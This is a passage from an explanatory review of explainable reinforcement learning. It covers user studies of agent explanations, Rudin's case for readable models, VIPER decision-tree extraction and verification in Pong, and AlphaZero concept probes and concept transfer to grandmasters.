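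The 120 participants were split into four groups of 30. After watching five clips and asking questions about them, they predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They received 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. The group given causal explanations averaged 10.90 points out of 16, significantly more than the group given no explanations (8.53) and the group told only which quantities an action would probably increase (8.97). The fourth group, given more detailed causal explanations, averaged 10.20, which was not significantly more than the group given no explanations.

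If only correct predictions count, the causal explanations raised accuracy from about 53 to 68 per cent. However, people may have learned as much about StarCraft as about the agent's network, because the graph describes how the game works and assumes that the agent tries to play it well. The model behind the explanations could predict the agent's action 94.7 per cent of the time in this game, which had only nine quantities and four actions. For a simulated walking robot, the same kind of model was correct 57 per cent of the time. This kind of model also requires someone who knows enough to draw the graph's arrows correctly.

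Alabdulkarim and colleagues train extra models alongside the policy, so they don't need a hand-drawn graph. When a person asks why the agent didn't take another route, a program simulates both routes and uses these models to compare the influence of each source of reward along them. A typical answer is that the other route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles and that the chosen route feels safer.

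Eighty-one people tried to predict whether an agent would go up or down on its way to a green square. They did not know which of the coloured shapes on the map were dangerous. The researchers designed the first round so that everyone would guess wrong, then gave them an explanation. The same shape stayed dangerous in the next two rounds.

Of the 21 people who received these explanations, 18 predicted both later rounds correctly, compared with 11 of the 20 who learned only which way the agent had gone, a statistically significant difference. Of those who saw a map of the agent's value at every point, 63 per cent predicted both rounds correctly, as did 67 per cent of those who saw the average values of the two routes. The study was too small to distinguish either result reliably from that of the new explanations.

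The task suited the new explanations unusually well because they named the dangerous objects, which was exactly what people needed to know for the next round. The explanations were also not fully faithful to the agent. The extra models do not choose its actions, and when the researchers combined the models' estimates to predict those actions, the predictions were right 72 to 76 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 83 per cent where at least one influence was strong, so the explanations seem more dependable when more is at stake.

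A more recent experiment involved several agents that divide tasks among themselves. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports that people answered more prediction questions correctly when an explanation distinguished events that were certain to happen from those that were only possible. This kind of explanation replaced ones that described each agent separately and left out how the agents depended on one another.

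### What ratings and predictions measure

Many studies only ask people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record opinions and cannot show whether an explanation works for a given problem. Someone who has misunderstood an agent usually doesn't know it, and may rate the explanation highly because it was easy to read. In the goal study, people rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, although it came second in accuracy.

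High ratings alone are weak evidence for a new method. *CausalXRL* (2026), which explains agents with causal graphs, reports average ratings of 4.63 out of 5 for helping people understand the agents and 4.75 for reliability. From these figures alone, a manager could not tell whether the participants were able to predict the agents' next actions.

Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, 89 per cent of the people who called their explanation useful also predicted both rounds correctly. Ratings can also reveal why an explanation fails, as the comments on the green heat maps did, and people are unlikely to keep using a display they dislike. But either measure can improve without the other. Huber and colleagues' participants chose the better agent more often after watching selected clips but were not significantly more satisfied with those clips for that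 task.

A prediction test compares a person's answer with what the agent does, so a false sense of understanding doesn't raise the score. Scores depend heavily on which situations are tested. In the strategy game, the rule "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health" produced correct predictions at one decision but failed badly at others. Madumal and colleagues therefore tested people on four clips of situations similar to the earlier ones and four clips of new situations, in which people had to combine what they had learned. Participants did slightly worse on the new situations.

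Correct predictions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either, since a simple account of the game may predict an agent well without matching what its network computes. They also do not show that a person can judge an agent's decisions. A doctor may know which drug a system will recommend and still have to work out whether it is right for the patient. Huber and colleagues asked people which agent should play on their behalf, which is the task in these studies closest to a manager's decision. Even with the best clips, people chose the worse agent about three times in ten, in a game whose rules they had learned in a few minutes.

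## Replacing the network with a decision tree or short program

Heat maps, reward bars and video clips explain the network's decisions but don't replace the network. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should instead use models they can read.

### Rudin's argument

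Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that aims to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour. She argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and people who cannot tell which cases those are can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. She adds that people rarely have to accept a black box, because it is a "myth" that readable models are necessarily less accurate.

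A perfect explanation could replace the model only if it were a copy of the model. AlphaGo's win rates and visit counts are faithful, but nobody could play Go from them alone, because they are only parts of a calculation. Even a copy that matches every output can misrepresent how the model works. In Rudin's example, a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in her data, so a copy that used race could predict the model's outputs fairly well. Anyone who read the copy would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

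The 90 per cent argument is strong when people know only the average rate of agreement. In Go, where each player makes about 75 moves in a game, a copy that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time would differ from it seven or eight times a game. But one can run both models on the case at hand and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. This catches the plainest failures, but not false reasons for a matching output. An approximate account with a known error can also give a manager a rough picture of a policy. Rudin doesn't object to such accounts as long as people call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

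Rudin's evidence that readable models do as well comes mostly from prediction tasks. COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a set of three rules had a similar error rate to COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret formula had no advantage over a public one, but is weak evidence about neural networks. Her work on failures in New York's electrical grid is more relevant. There, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent, and readable models became the most accurate after they had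 helped her team find faults in the data.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. When data are limited, many different models are usually nearly equal in accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. This argument is weaker for an agent like AlphaGo, which can generate millions of new games.

*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that a small decision tree can represent a perfect policy for a maze. In a flat maze, the number of questions per decision grows only with the logarithm of the number of obstacles. Each question may combine several coordinates in a formula, though, and the proof doesn't show that people find such trees easy to read.

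No readable program plays Go nearly as well as KataGo, which makes the best game-playing systems a counterexample to Rudin's claim that readable models can match the accuracy of black boxes. She makes that claim most firmly for data with naturally meaningful features, but she thinks that even image-recognition networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy. She writes that she has not yet come across a high-stakes task that needs a black box. The dispute is therefore about which tasks resemble predicting an arrest and which resemble Go. She proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task, which would help settle the dispute case by case.

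### VIPER: a tree that learns from a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use a trained network as a teacher for a decision tree. The tree asks yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, until it reaches an action. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. The network plays several games, and a program records each state and the network's choice.
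2. The program gives each state s a weight, w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a). This is the value the network expects from the state minus the value of the worst action there.
3. It draws a training set from the records, picking states in proportion to their weights, and fits a tree that predicts the network's choices.
4. The tree plays the next games. In every state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done.
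5. The program adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree. After many rounds it keeps the best one.

The tree has to play because its small mistakes lead to states that the network never reaches in its own games. Without step 4, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

VIPER weights each state by the gap between its best and worst actions, the same measure HIGHLIGHTS uses to select clips. In the earlier Ms. Pac-Man example, VIPER would be 15 times as likely to sample the junction with the ghost as the quiet corridor.

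Bastani and colleagues show why this matters with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor. To add numbers to their example, suppose that a side door near the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end gives 299.5. A policy of always going left agrees with the best policy at every step except the door, which it walks past, so it gets no reward. A policy of always going right disagrees with the best policy until the final step, yet its reward is only 0.5 lower. The rate of agreement therefore doesn't reliably show how well a copy performs.

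For Atari Pong, the teacher was a network that won every game 21–0. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games and produced a tree with 769 nodes that also won 21–0. A VIPER tree about a sixth that size, with 127 nodes, won by an average of 20 points. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes to win 21–0.

The network receives the screen image, while the tree receives an easier input of seven numbers that describe the position and motion of the ball and paddle. Another program has to extract these numbers from the image, and nobody will find that program's mistakes by reading the tree.

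### What could be proved

Bastani and colleagues chose trees because a computer can check them. At five random states in Pong, they calculated how far the tree's seven input numbers could change before it chose a different action. Each calculation took less than three seconds. For a network with the same inputs, a standard checking tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree calculations show that small measurement errors wouldn't change the tree's action in those five states, but they don't show that the action was right.

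"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" could not prove that its decision tree never loses at Atari Pong, because it had no exact description of how the game moves the ball. It therefore uses a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. Its method, VIPER, produced a tree with 31 nodes that kept the ball in play for the maximum of 250 steps in all 50 test games.

To prove that the tree never misses, one only needs to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always bounces back up within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies to the next bounce. The tree divides all possible situations into regions. Within each region, the action is fixed and the ball and paddle follow simple linear formulas. A program can therefore search all of the infinitely many starting positions at once for one where the ball doesn't bounce back in time.

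The program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. This fault had not appeared in the 50 test games, which the tree had played perfectly. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to force a safer action near the edge. The program then proved that the repaired tree never misses, assuming that the ball never moves too slowly up or down and that it bounces without losing speed. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

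### A replacement or an explanation

The original network did not make the mistake near the edge. If the tree controls the paddle, the fault and the later proof both apply to how the paddle will behave. If the network keeps control and an official receives the tree as an explanation, the tree shows a fault that the network doesn't have. The proof for the repaired tree would be just as misleading, because the network may have faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it does.

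Saulières counts 54 works that train a readable policy from the start and 34 that fit a readable copy to a policy that has already been trained. Half of these copies are decision trees.

A copy used as an explanation may also be hard to read. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fit trees and equations to Atari agents and ask people to use such a copy to predict what the agent will do. Someone who reads the copy correctly will predict the network's action only where the two agree. The copies also use 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and these have no agreed meaning such as "distance to the ghost". One equation in a related paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), adds up eight such numbers with weights like 0.000277, so a person can check the arithmetic without learning anything about the game.

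High agreement can also be trivial. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues studied took the same action throughout, so a tree with no questions would match it perfectly. Anyone who reports an agreement rate should also report the rate achieved by always guessing the agent's most common action.

### How close readable policies come to networks

Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained decision trees directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher network to copy (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*). They compared these trees with a network and with trees copied from a network. The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes, and the copied trees averaged about 290.

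| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 476 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −80 | −75 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −57 | −150 |

The trees match the network on the first three tasks but fail badly at landing, where a score of 200 is the usual pass mark. Marton and colleagues think that trees work better on tasks with distinct categories than on tasks governed by physics. A tree that tests one quantity at a time has to approximate a smooth movement with many small steps.

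Larger trees do better. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that give the action. On one version of the landing task, their tree scored 233, well above the 149 of the network it had learned from. On simulated robots, however, the trees scored far below the networks, with 5,023 against 8,898 for a running robot and 1,815 against 3,917 for a walking one. VIPER's tree came much closer to its teacher on the running task, with 4,014 against 4,189, but that teacher was weaker and the tree had 9,757 nodes.

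Ringer and Tokic also cut branches from their trees and measured the score after each cut. In another version of the landing task, a tree with 32 leaves still averaged 206, or 78 per cent of the network's score. Its scores varied widely between landings, with a standard deviation of 91, so an approver would need to see the worst landings as well as the average.

Some practical tasks need only small trees. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) reports that trees with at most 31 questions approached the network's performance over 14 days of test data.

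Language models can now write readable policies directly. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes a 59-line Python program for the landing task. The program earned 67 per cent of a network's average reward but landed successfully more often, so the better policy depends on what the designers reward.

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program for each of six Atari games, watch the result and revise the code. Judged by their best games, the programs scored higher than a network trained for 20 million steps in three games (Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby) and lower in the other three (Pong, Breakout and Freeway). The Pong program shows how simple such a policy can be. An early version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, but the paddle arrived late and the program lost by 8 points. The revised version, which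 won by 18, moves the paddle towards the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed, roughly where the ball will be five steps later. Like VIPER's tree, these programs receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw screen.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to write policies for multiplayer games, and can ask the model to include comments that describe the intended strategy. These comments don't affect how the program runs, so a person who reads only the comments is again relying on an explanation that may be wrong.

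Marton and colleagues give an example of how reading a policy can help someone judge it. Their agent crossed a small grid to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time. Its decision tree had rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, but none for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They then trained it on varied layouts, and the new tree included the goal. Reading the tree revealed a problem that the agent's perfect score did not, although the readers were the researchers and the grid was designed to expose this kind of mistake.

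### How researchers measured readability

Most of this research measures readability without testing it on readers. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves, and acknowledge that user studies are still needed. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits the scheduling programs it produces to a depth of four because deeper ones are harder to understand, even though they perform better.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made the largest comparison, with about 40,000 policies copied from networks. They rewrote each policy as plain Python, with every operation spelled out. They used the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision by hand, and the program's size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

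A tree can be large even though each decision uses only a small part of it. VIPER's Pong tree contains 384 questions, but a single decision uses only those along one path, at most 16. An operator could check one action by following that path, while a manager who wants to understand the whole policy would have to read all 384. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that even a single decision is too hard for a person to follow if the tree is deep. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

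No type of policy was best for every task in Kohler and colleagues' comparison. A small tree was the best compromise for Pong, and a very small neural network was best for the landing task. None of their policies reached the pass mark in Seaquest, a submarine game they describe with 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. The amount of numbers needed to describe a situation best predicted how readable a good policy could be. Kohler and colleagues say their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, but they did not test whether people understood these policies.

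### Why Go has no readable equal

None of these methods has produced a strong Go player. Pong can be reduced to a few meaningful numbers, while a Go board has 361 points whose importance depends on the stones around them. A stone's safety depends on the empty points next to its whole group, and often on a fight elsewhere on the board. A tree that tests one point at a time would need separate branches for a huge number of shapes and positions. Someone could give the tree more useful quantities, such as the number of empty points next to each group, but would then have to write rules for judging whether a group will survive, which is much of what makes Go difficult.

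AlphaGo uses a second, quicker policy to play games out to the end. This policy adds up weights for small patterns of stones, which makes it closer to readable than the main policy network. But it is much weaker, and it has many thousands of patterns, too many for a person to read.

A replacement that copied AlphaGo's final moves without looking ahead would also have to reproduce the results of thousands of simulations. A program could search ahead itself, and the rules of a tree search are short enough to read. But AlphaGo's search relies on the value network, which would remain as opaque as before.

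*AutoHarness* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with simpler games. A language model wrote complete policies as code for 16 one-player text games. They outperformed GPT-5.2, a strong language model, on three games, matched it on eight and did worse on five. This experiment left out two-player games because a good policy has to reason about the opponent, which often requires a search during play.

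*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) derives short logical rules from 1,297 chess moves by beginners. The rules use terms from chess teaching, such as "fork", a move after which the moved piece attacks two enemy pieces at once. They imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is still far from the play of a grandmaster or AlphaZero.

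## AlphaZero: finding chess concepts and teaching them to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so its network might not use any of the ideas that chess players use, such as king safety. In that case, any explanation in chess terms would be made up afterwards. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether such ideas can be found in the network. A second team, including several of the same researchers, looked for ideas in the network that people don't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

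### Concept probes

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one, mobility, scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The researchers took some concepts from the scoring formula of the chess program Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more.

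AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 successive layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A concept probe is a simple model that tries to calculate the concept from one of these lists:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

Here z₁ to zₙ are the numbers the layer produces, and the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b belong to the probe. The researchers chose the weights that minimise

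average of (g(z) − c)² + λ × Σ |wᵢ|

where c is the true value of the concept. The first term measures the probe's errors on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets how severe it is. The penalty pushes many weights to zero, which makes the probe sparse, meaning that it relies on relatively few of the layer's numbers. AlphaZero's own weights do not change during any of this. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts its total into a probability.

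The researchers then scored each probe on 30,000 positions that were not in its training data. A score of 1 means the probe always gives the right value, and a score near 0 means it does no better than guessing.

The probe has to be simple because a large neural network could work out king safety from the board by itself, so its success would be little evidence of what AlphaZero had learned. A probe limited to multiplying and adding will succeed only if the layer already contains the concept in an accessible form. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw description of the board and on a version of AlphaZero with random weights. For many concepts, both sets of probes did poorly and the probes on the trained network did much better, so the trained network must have learned to compute something closely related to those concepts.

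### What AlphaZero learned, and when

The researchers repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved at different points in a million steps of training. They plotted the results for each concept as a surface, with training time along one side, depth in the network along the other, and the probe's score as the height. They call these what–when–where plots because each shows what the concept is and when and where it appears in the network during training.

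In many of the plots, scores stay low until about 32,000 steps, or 3 per cent of the training. After that, they rise quickly through roughly the first ten layers of the network, then level off. The later layers are apparently used to choose a move or compute something that isn't on the researchers' list. One exception is the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. It keeps rising through the network, perhaps because detecting the threat requires looking a move ahead.

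To find out which concepts were related to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, the researchers tried to predict its value estimate from six concepts used by the chess engine Stockfish. Material, the combined worth of each side's pieces, and space were the first to improve the prediction, after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help only after 8,000 steps and became much more important from 32,000. When the researchers predicted the value estimate from only the number of each type of piece, the relative worth of each piece settled close to the textbook values after 128,000 steps.

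Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and one of the paper's authors, studied games between four versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 training steps had only a crude understanding of material. The version from 32,000 steps understood material well and won all 100 of their games. The next version, from 64,000 steps, was better mainly at judging king safety, and the one from 128,000 steps could tell much more reliably which attacks would succeed. His account agrees well with the calculations, although he saw only the versions' games.

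The match with human concepts is only approximate. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them the probe's score for White was higher than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures because its search can stop halfway through an exchange, whereas Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's estimate of who is ahead therefore seems to reflect some upcoming moves that Stockfish's formula leaves out.

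### Why a readable concept may not be used

A probe can find information about a concept in a layer even if the network never uses that information. McGrath and colleagues found a likely example in "imbalance", a Stockfish concept. A probe could read it from early layers but not from the last layer before the network computes its move probabilities and value. Imbalance also contributed almost nothing to predictions of AlphaZero's value estimate.

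A probe can also succeed by detecting something that correlates with the concept. If exposed kings usually have few pawns near them, a probe for king safety could score well by counting pawns. In a 2021 version of their paper, McGrath and colleagues write that their method measures correlation "and not causation in any forms". This also applies to predicting AlphaZero's value, because king safety could help predict the value even if it plays no part in producing it.

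To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the relevant activity and see whether the move changes. Others have since done this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The probes also cover only the network, while AlphaZero's move depends on the search too. So even if king safety can be read from the network, a commentator can't conclude that AlphaZero played a particular move to protect its king.

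Known concepts may also be least helpful in the layers closest to the network's decision. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different kind of chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in its deeper layers. McGrath and colleagues had tried to break down the activity of AlphaZero's later layers without using human concepts, but could not explain most of the patterns they found.

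### Searching for concepts without names

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for such unexplained concepts. It first appeared as a preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023). A probe needs somebody to supply a concept and its value in each position, whereas Schut and colleagues start from AlphaZero's preferences.

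The researchers first looked for positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training disagreed about the best move. The stronger version had probably learned something about those positions that the weaker one had not. They then ran the tree search and recorded the line of play AlphaZero chose and one it rejected. They left out pairs whose lines had similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them might have been arbitrary.

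Each position in a line produces a list of numbers z in a given layer. The researchers look for a list of weights v, one for each of these numbers, that gives the preferred line a higher total at every step:

minimise Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ₜ from the rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The list v is the concept, and specialists call it a concept vector. Minimising the sum of its absolute values makes it sparse, as the penalty does for a probe. (Weights of zero would also satisfy the formula as written, so a useful calculation has to demand some minimum gap between the two sides.)

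Suppose a layer produces only three numbers and the minimum gap is 1. The table shows how far the preferred line is above or below the rejected one at two steps.

| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The smallest solution is v = (2, 0, 0). It produces a gap of 2 × 0.5 = 1 at both steps and gives zero weight to the two numbers that do not consistently favour the preferred line. In the real network, one layer that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 numbers. They also added rejected lines that branch off later in the preferred line, so fewer vectors fit by accident. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality.

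Such a vector has no name, so the researchers illustrate it with other positions, called prototypes, in which it also separates the preferred line from a rejected one. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

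The lines of play come directly from AlphaZero's search. It is less certain that one concept lies behind several of them, because many different ideas could explain why AlphaZero chose a given line. In the preprint, the researchers test whether the network uses a concept by amplifying that concept in the network's activity.

### Removing concepts that are useless or familiar

The next stage tested whether another program could learn from the vectors. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

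For the concepts that remained, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But students trained on prototypes also did better on the random positions, so the prototypes seem to be good training material in general, and some of what the students learned was not specific to one concept.

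The researchers then removed concepts that were as typical of human games as of AlphaZero's. They fed positions from both kinds of game into AlphaZero's network and found the main patterns of activity that each kind produced. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero-game patterns than from the human-game patterns, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first stage and 17 or 18 would pass both.

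This second filter compares a concept with the AlphaZero network's internal representations of a sample of grandmaster games. It can show that a pattern is less typical of human play, but not that players don't know it, because they may know an idea and rarely have a chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that the parts of a new concept may be familiar, and look for novelty in how AlphaZero combines them and when it applies them.

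### Lessons for four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former holders of a world championship title. The test had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster tried to find the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same puzzles again, this time with the lines AlphaZero preferred.
3. They tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

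According to the preprint, the grandmasters worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. Each saw between 24 and 31 different positions, or 36 to 48 puzzles if the first set is counted twice. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never told the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and gave no reasons in words. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts, and in the preprint a correct move counts as wrong if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

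| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. The published version has 7 of 15 but still reports a rise of only 6 points. All four grandmasters improved in both versions, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

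In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster chose a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, where Black can chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The black pawn has now moved and can't go back, which leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later AlphaZero gives up its queen, usually counted as 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as 6. White gets no immediate return and continues to bring out its pieces, yet it has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the black pawn had stayed where it was.

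A chess player can understand that comparison and check it with any strong program. But the explanation comes from the researchers. The grandmaster saw only the moves and had to work out from them how important the pawn was.

In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster missed this idea too, and later called the pawn move "not natural". Schut and colleagues describe the shared concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals, but admit that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common. This grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept, and two of the four new ones after the lesson.

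The grandmasters did not learn every concept. The preprint describes one such failure. In the published version, scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues suggest that the puzzles varied in difficulty, that some concepts were harder to teach, and that the grandmasters sometimes thought too long about a position.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

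Each phase had four puzzles per concept, so a grandmaster's score could rise by luck. Before the lesson, the grandmasters solved 25 per cent of the puzzles. A player with that chance of solving each puzzle would get at least two out of four right about 26 per cent of the time without learning anything. The rise from none to two for the queen-sacrifice concept is therefore weak evidence of learning on its own.

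The results for all 13 concepts together are stronger, though less precise than the published version suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how far chance could have shifted the average, and 0.12 seems too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

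Even if the improvement was real, it may not have come from learning the concepts. There was no control group, so the grandmasters may simply have got used to the task. They may also have realised that the obvious move was usually wrong and started looking for stranger ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players of this standard, who routinely look for unusual moves. That is reasonable, but the student programs' gains also suggest that these positions teach something general. A better test would give a second group AlphaZero's solutions to equally difficult puzzles on unrelated concepts. If both groups improved equally on the final puzzles, the particular concepts would not have mattered.

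As in the studies of Go professionals, a move counted as correct only if the program, here AlphaZero, would play it, so a player who found an equally good alternative got no credit. AlphaZero's preference can also be a product of one training run rather than a fact about chess. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the networks' choices in a well-known opening where many experts consider two replies equally good. In two runs the network gave one reply a probability of about 90 per cent, and in the other two it gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. These were the network's preferences without search, and Schut and colleagues left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about the same, which should reduce the problem.

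The published version appeared 17 months after the preprint and reports the same experiment, with no additional participants and no control group. Its conclusions are more careful, stating that the result "should only be seen as a proof of concept" and calling for a larger study. The puzzles are public, so other researchers could repeat the lessons with other players. They could not repeat the search for concepts, because AlphaZero's code and games are not available. They also cannot check how the grandmasters' answers were marked, because the individual answers are private.

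### Who could learn from examples alone

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly to avoid the mistakes that a written explanation can introduce, such as a false reason for a move by AlphaZero. Learners have to work out the reason themselves, as Go professionals do when they study a program's win rates, and they may get it wrong. Without an agreed description of the concept, a teacher can't easily correct them.

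This way of teaching demands a lot of the learner. The grandmasters, who rank in the top 0.004 per cent of rated players, found the positions "very complicated", and one said an idea was hard to spot even after seeing AlphaZero's solution. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected that only people at the limit of human knowledge could learn something beyond it. They use the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term "zone of proximal development" for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. For a club player, a queen sacrifice that pays off 20 moves later probably lies well outside that zone. The researchers note that other people may need other teaching methods, and suggest letting learners try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would at least show a weaker player what was wrong with the obvious move.

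Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher, worked on the two chess studies and on the proof that attribution scores can be no better than guessing. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a November 2026 magazine article about her work. She now focuses on teaching people at least part of what a network has learned. She says this is urgent because she wants her young children to be able to become experts in something and to keep the satisfaction of deep understanding. According to the article, the grandmasters' comments suggest some explicit understanding of AlphaZero's ideas, but it is hard to judge how complete that understanding was.

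According to the same article, the method probably would not work as well in science, where nothing obviously corresponds to a chess puzzle. Scientists would also be unhappy with a method they could apply but not fully explain to colleagues. Schut and colleagues think their approach could be extended to other systems, but they tried it only on AlphaZero. They chose chess partly because checking whether a new idea is useful is easier there than in science or medicine. A chess player can play out AlphaZero's line and the rejected one from the same position, as often as necessary. A doctor who studies a treatment system's recommendations can see what happened to a patient after one treatment, but not what would have happened after another.

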